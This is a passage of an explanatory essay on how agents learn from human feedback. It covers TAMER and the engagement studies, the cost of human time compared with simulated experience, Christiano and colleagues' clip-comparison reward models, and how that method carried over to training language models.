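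Competition worked better. In a study with 85 participants, *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018) found that a leaderboard of agents' scores increased trainers' engagement and improved the agents. Messages telling trainers how their agents ranked led more people to continue. At the museum, where families and friends trained agents side by side, a leaderboard also improved performance, especially among the best agents, but didn't significantly increase how much feedback trainers gave.

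The museum researchers also asked whether an agent could learn from trainers' faces, so that trainers wouldn't have to press keys. They trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether a key press was praise or criticism. It was right 66% of the time for the control group and 78% for people who were competing and believed that the agent would learn from their expressions. The researchers then retrained agents on the recorded sessions, replacing each key press with the network's prediction. In three of the four groups, the agents did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every key press. The network also made predictions only at moments when someone had pressed a key, and a smile at any other time might have nothing to do with the agent.

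These studies show that trainers' attention declines over time and that a well-chosen display can hold it for longer. The idea that the need for attention limited the field is conjecture, because all of these agents learned their tasks in minutes or hours. An agent that needs much more experience than that requires more attention than trainers can practically give.

### Building the interface

Written advice and explanations needed a lot of preparation. Someone had to connect each word in a rule to the agent's sensors, and Kuhlmann and colleagues' parser still often made mistakes after training on hundreds of hand-translated sentences. The trainers who marked cars and lanes in *Enduro* relied on a program that detected them. None of this work would carry over to another game without changes.

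Approval is different, because the same two keys work for any task. But the designers of early TAMER agents still had to rebuild the agent's description of the situation for each one. In the museum's version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the game supplied a grid of 16 by 21 tiles, each with 14 possible values. The researchers reduced this to the properties of the two most important objects near Mario, ranking pits first, then enemies and useful items, then blocks. They added Mario's speed and whether he was beside a wall.

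In 2017, Deep TAMER removed much of this programming by learning from screen images instead, yet live approval remained a small field. Building interfaces therefore can't be the main obstacle to research on approval, though it may well have been for advice and explanations. The experiments usually counted signals and training time rather than hours of programming, so the amount of programming required is also conjecture.

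### Whether the gains last

A human trainer can give an agent a very large early advantage. One of the museum researchers trained Mario agents that reached 120 points after 12 attempts at the first level, while an agent that learned from the score with Sarsa took about 500. But a more sophisticated version of Sarsa, which organised the game by objects and divided the task into parts, needed only about 50. After 300 attempts it scored 149.48, close to the best possible. Better autonomous learning had removed most of the human trainer's speed advantage and reached a higher score. The TAMER agents in Tetris also levelled off, far below programs that played thousands of games.

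However, the gains don't always fade. When Knox and Stone combined a trainer's approval with the task's reward, the best combinations earned more total reward during learning and performed better at the end than either signal alone. That result comes from one small task, Mountain Car. The HIL-SERL robots are stronger evidence because they failed all three tasks on which the researchers tried reward alone, so there was no autonomous learner to catch up.

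Researchers have measured gains from human guidance that fade in some tasks and last in others. A learner without guidance can catch up if it finds the reward and gets enough practice.

### What experience costs

Most of the methods described so far use human time to reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. This is worthwhile only if the experience costs more than the human time, and simulation made experience very cheap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives prices from a study in which agents learned Atari games from people's judgements. Training one agent took about a day on a rented computer and cost about $25, while five hours of human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

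They also note that learning to play such a game well takes thousands of hours of experience. Watching 1,000 hours of play at normal speed would take one person 25 forty-hour weeks and cost over $7,000 at the same wage. A method that requires someone to watch throughout would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. It could still be worthwhile if it cut the experience needed to a few minutes, as Deep TAMER did in Bowling, but it would have to do this in every game.

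These are the costs of one study at 2017 prices. They may have led researchers to choose autonomous learning over human teaching, but this is conjecture. If so, live teaching should do better where experience remains expensive, as it does for physical robots.

### Small tests and no shared benchmark

Some of the best-known results come from very few trainers. One person taught the TurtleBot with COACH, two of the researchers taught the *Minecraft* agent, and nine people trained the Bowling agents. Other studies were larger. GUIDE had 50 participants and the three engagement studies had 51, 85 and 561, but all four still used simple games.

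The lack of shared data is a more general problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers usually collect their own human guidance, which is expensive. The trainers' expertise, the equipment, the amount of data and the experimenters' bias can all greatly affect the results, so one team may report a better score than another because of its trainers rather than its algorithm. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend public datasets on which everyone can test their methods.

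Recorded demonstrations can be reused because they stay the same whichever agent learns from them. Feedback that depends on what the agent has been doing is harder to reuse in this way. As with the stored signals in Deep COACH, praise for a detour would mislead an agent that already knows a better route. A simulated teacher can respond to the current policy, but earlier comparisons showed that its results may not hold for people.

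The lack of a benchmark certainly makes published results harder to compare. Whether a benchmark would have attracted more researchers is conjecture.

### Comparing clips

Christiano and colleagues wanted to keep human judgement as the source of the goal but reduce the human time by several orders of magnitude. Their method has three processes, which run at the same time, each at its own pace:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
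2. The program picks pairs of clips from recordings of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A person marks which is better, that they are equally good or that she can't compare them.
3. A reward model, which is a neural network, trains on all the comparisons so far and supplies the predicted reward.

The reward model predicts a reward for each step and adds up the rewards in each clip. It converts the two totals into a probability that the person prefers one clip to the other, using the same formula as Pref-GUIDE. If the totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the probability that she prefers A is 0.73. If she chooses B, training lowers the predicted rewards for the steps in A and raises those for the steps in B. She doesn't say which step decided her choice, but over many comparisons the model learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of steps that keep appearing in the clips she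 prefers.

To allow for slips, the method assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability never goes above 95%. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the person's answer. If the totals differ by 7 and the person chooses the lower one, the penalty is about 3 instead of about 7 without this allowance, so one wrong click has less influence on the model.

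The program trains several reward models on different samples of the data and has a person judge the pairs on which the models disagree most. This was meant to make each judgment more useful, but in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Contractors gave most of the comparisons after reading one or two sentences about the task. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that learned from the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. Agents improved in most of them, but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Enduro*, the agent trained on human feedback did better than a standard agent that learned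 from the game's score, because people favoured any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so luck may have affected individual games.

The researchers also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour. Another robot took 800 comparisons to learn to run on one leg, and a car in *Enduro* took about 1,300 to learn to keep level with the traffic. These results directly demonstrate that people can set the goal through comparisons, although the researchers gave the comparisons themselves.

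### What the method took from TAMER and what it gave up

TAMER also trains a model on human judgements and lets the agent use it when the person gives no feedback. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main differences from their method are that TAMER learns from ratings instead of comparisons, has the person watch the agent as it acts, and had worked only on tasks that an agent can learn orders of magnitude faster than theirs.

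| | TAMER | Clip comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| What the person watches | The agent as it acts | Pairs of recorded clips |
| What she gives | Praise or criticism | A choice between two clips |
| What the model predicts | Her approval of an action | A reward for each step |
| How the agent uses the prediction | Takes the action with the highest one | Tries to maximise the total over time |
| When her input can change behaviour | At the next action | After further training |

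The method scaled better largely because the person no longer had to keep pace with the agent. A few hours of comparisons trained a reward model that could then score every step of thousands of hours of play. The researchers estimate that this cut human interaction by a factor of about 1,000. Several contractors could share the work and stop when they liked. Since they judged recordings, the program also didn't have to estimate their reaction times.

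Comparisons have their own advantages. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores, especially in the robotics tasks. When a program acted as the teacher, a model trained on comparisons also did much better in those tasks than one trained on exact scores. Human inconsistency played no part in that test, so the advantage probably arose because the scores varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither kind of input was consistently better. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* adds that judging a stretch of behaviour is much less demanding than judging single actions, because the person can see the outcome.

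The agent has to plan ahead to maximise the total predicted reward, which brings back the risk of praise loops. The method reduces this risk because a person who chooses between two clips can't praise both, and because the program rescales the predicted rewards to average zero. The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agent. They did so because an ending can reveal whether the agent has succeeded, but this change is similar to the one that had allowed Knox and Stone's agents to plan ahead.

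However, people have to keep comparing clips while the agent trains, although they can work far more slowly than it does. When the researchers used only clips from the beginning of training, the reward model learned just part of what mattered. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. DAgger deals with the same problem for demonstrations.

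In return, the person gave up most of what the other methods let her express. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. She can't use it to suggest a better action, as in a correction, or to identify the feature that mattered, as in an explanation. She also can't step in when she sees the agent about to make a mistake, and she has to wait to find out whether her answers had any effect.

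### From clips to written answers

Developers of language models later adopted the same design. People compare answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The method suits text because people can read stored answers at any time and most requests have no score like an Atari game's. Work on the comparisons themselves continues, and *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with comparing behaviours in groups instead of pairs.

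Human feedback as a whole is no longer a small field. The kind of feedback that spread consists of judgements that people can give without being present while the agent runs, and that a program can reuse many times.

Demonstrations had become common earlier and have the same two properties. A language model's initial training is close to behavioural cloning, since the model learns to predict the next word in text people have written.

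Robot interventions don't fit this pattern. They require constant attention and a special controller, yet both HIL-SERL and π\*0.6 use them. We would expect this if the field stayed small because simulated practice is easy to get. A real robot can't practise faster than real time, it wears out, and someone may have to supervise it anyway. Having a teacher attend to its practice then adds little to the time and labour already required. Of the five explanations, the relative availability of experience and human time fits the exceptions best. The need for attention matters mainly when experience is easy to get.

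### Old obstacles after language models

Language models have also revived the idea of teaching by comment. In *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*, for example, models train on their own revised answers. Suppose a model summarises a news report and leaves out the date, and a person writes, "Say when it happened." The model adds the date. The program then trains the model to produce the improved summary from the original request, without the comment, so the summary serves as a demonstration that the person didn't have to write.

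Language models remove much of the old parsing work. Krening and colleagues' filter mistook some advice for warnings because the advice included a reason. A language model can usually tell from context that "when" refers to the date of the event. It can also use a comment that praises one part of an answer, criticises another and gives a reason, whereas a key press would have reduced all of this to a single number.

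A model can understand a comment correctly even when the comment is wrong. If the person gives the wrong date, a model that follows instructions well will put that date in its answer and then train on it, so a better parser can increase the effect of a teacher's mistakes. Maclin and Shavlik's agents could unlearn bad advice because the game's reward counted against it, but a summary has no such reward unless someone supplies a way to check it.

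The model also has to learn how far a comment applies. "Say when it happened" is good advice for news reports but not for recipes, and one revised summary doesn't show which kinds of text the advice covers. The teacher can specify this in her comment, if she thinks of it, or correct the model again when it applies the advice too widely.

Expert feedback also remains hard to get. Contractors given two sentences of instruction could judge a clip of *Pong* in a few seconds, but their comparisons were often no more useful than a smaller number generated by a program that knew the score. Christiano and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes and to disagreement between contractors. Judging a legal argument or a long proof takes much longer, and few people can do it. Writing a useful comment on one takes longer still, because the teacher has to find the error as well as notice that something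 is wrong.

Language removes less of the difficulty for robots. The model behind π\*0.6 accepts written instructions, but its teachers correct it by taking control of the robot. A person can easily write "hold the cup upright", but can't describe a faulty grip precisely enough to replace a few seconds of demonstration.
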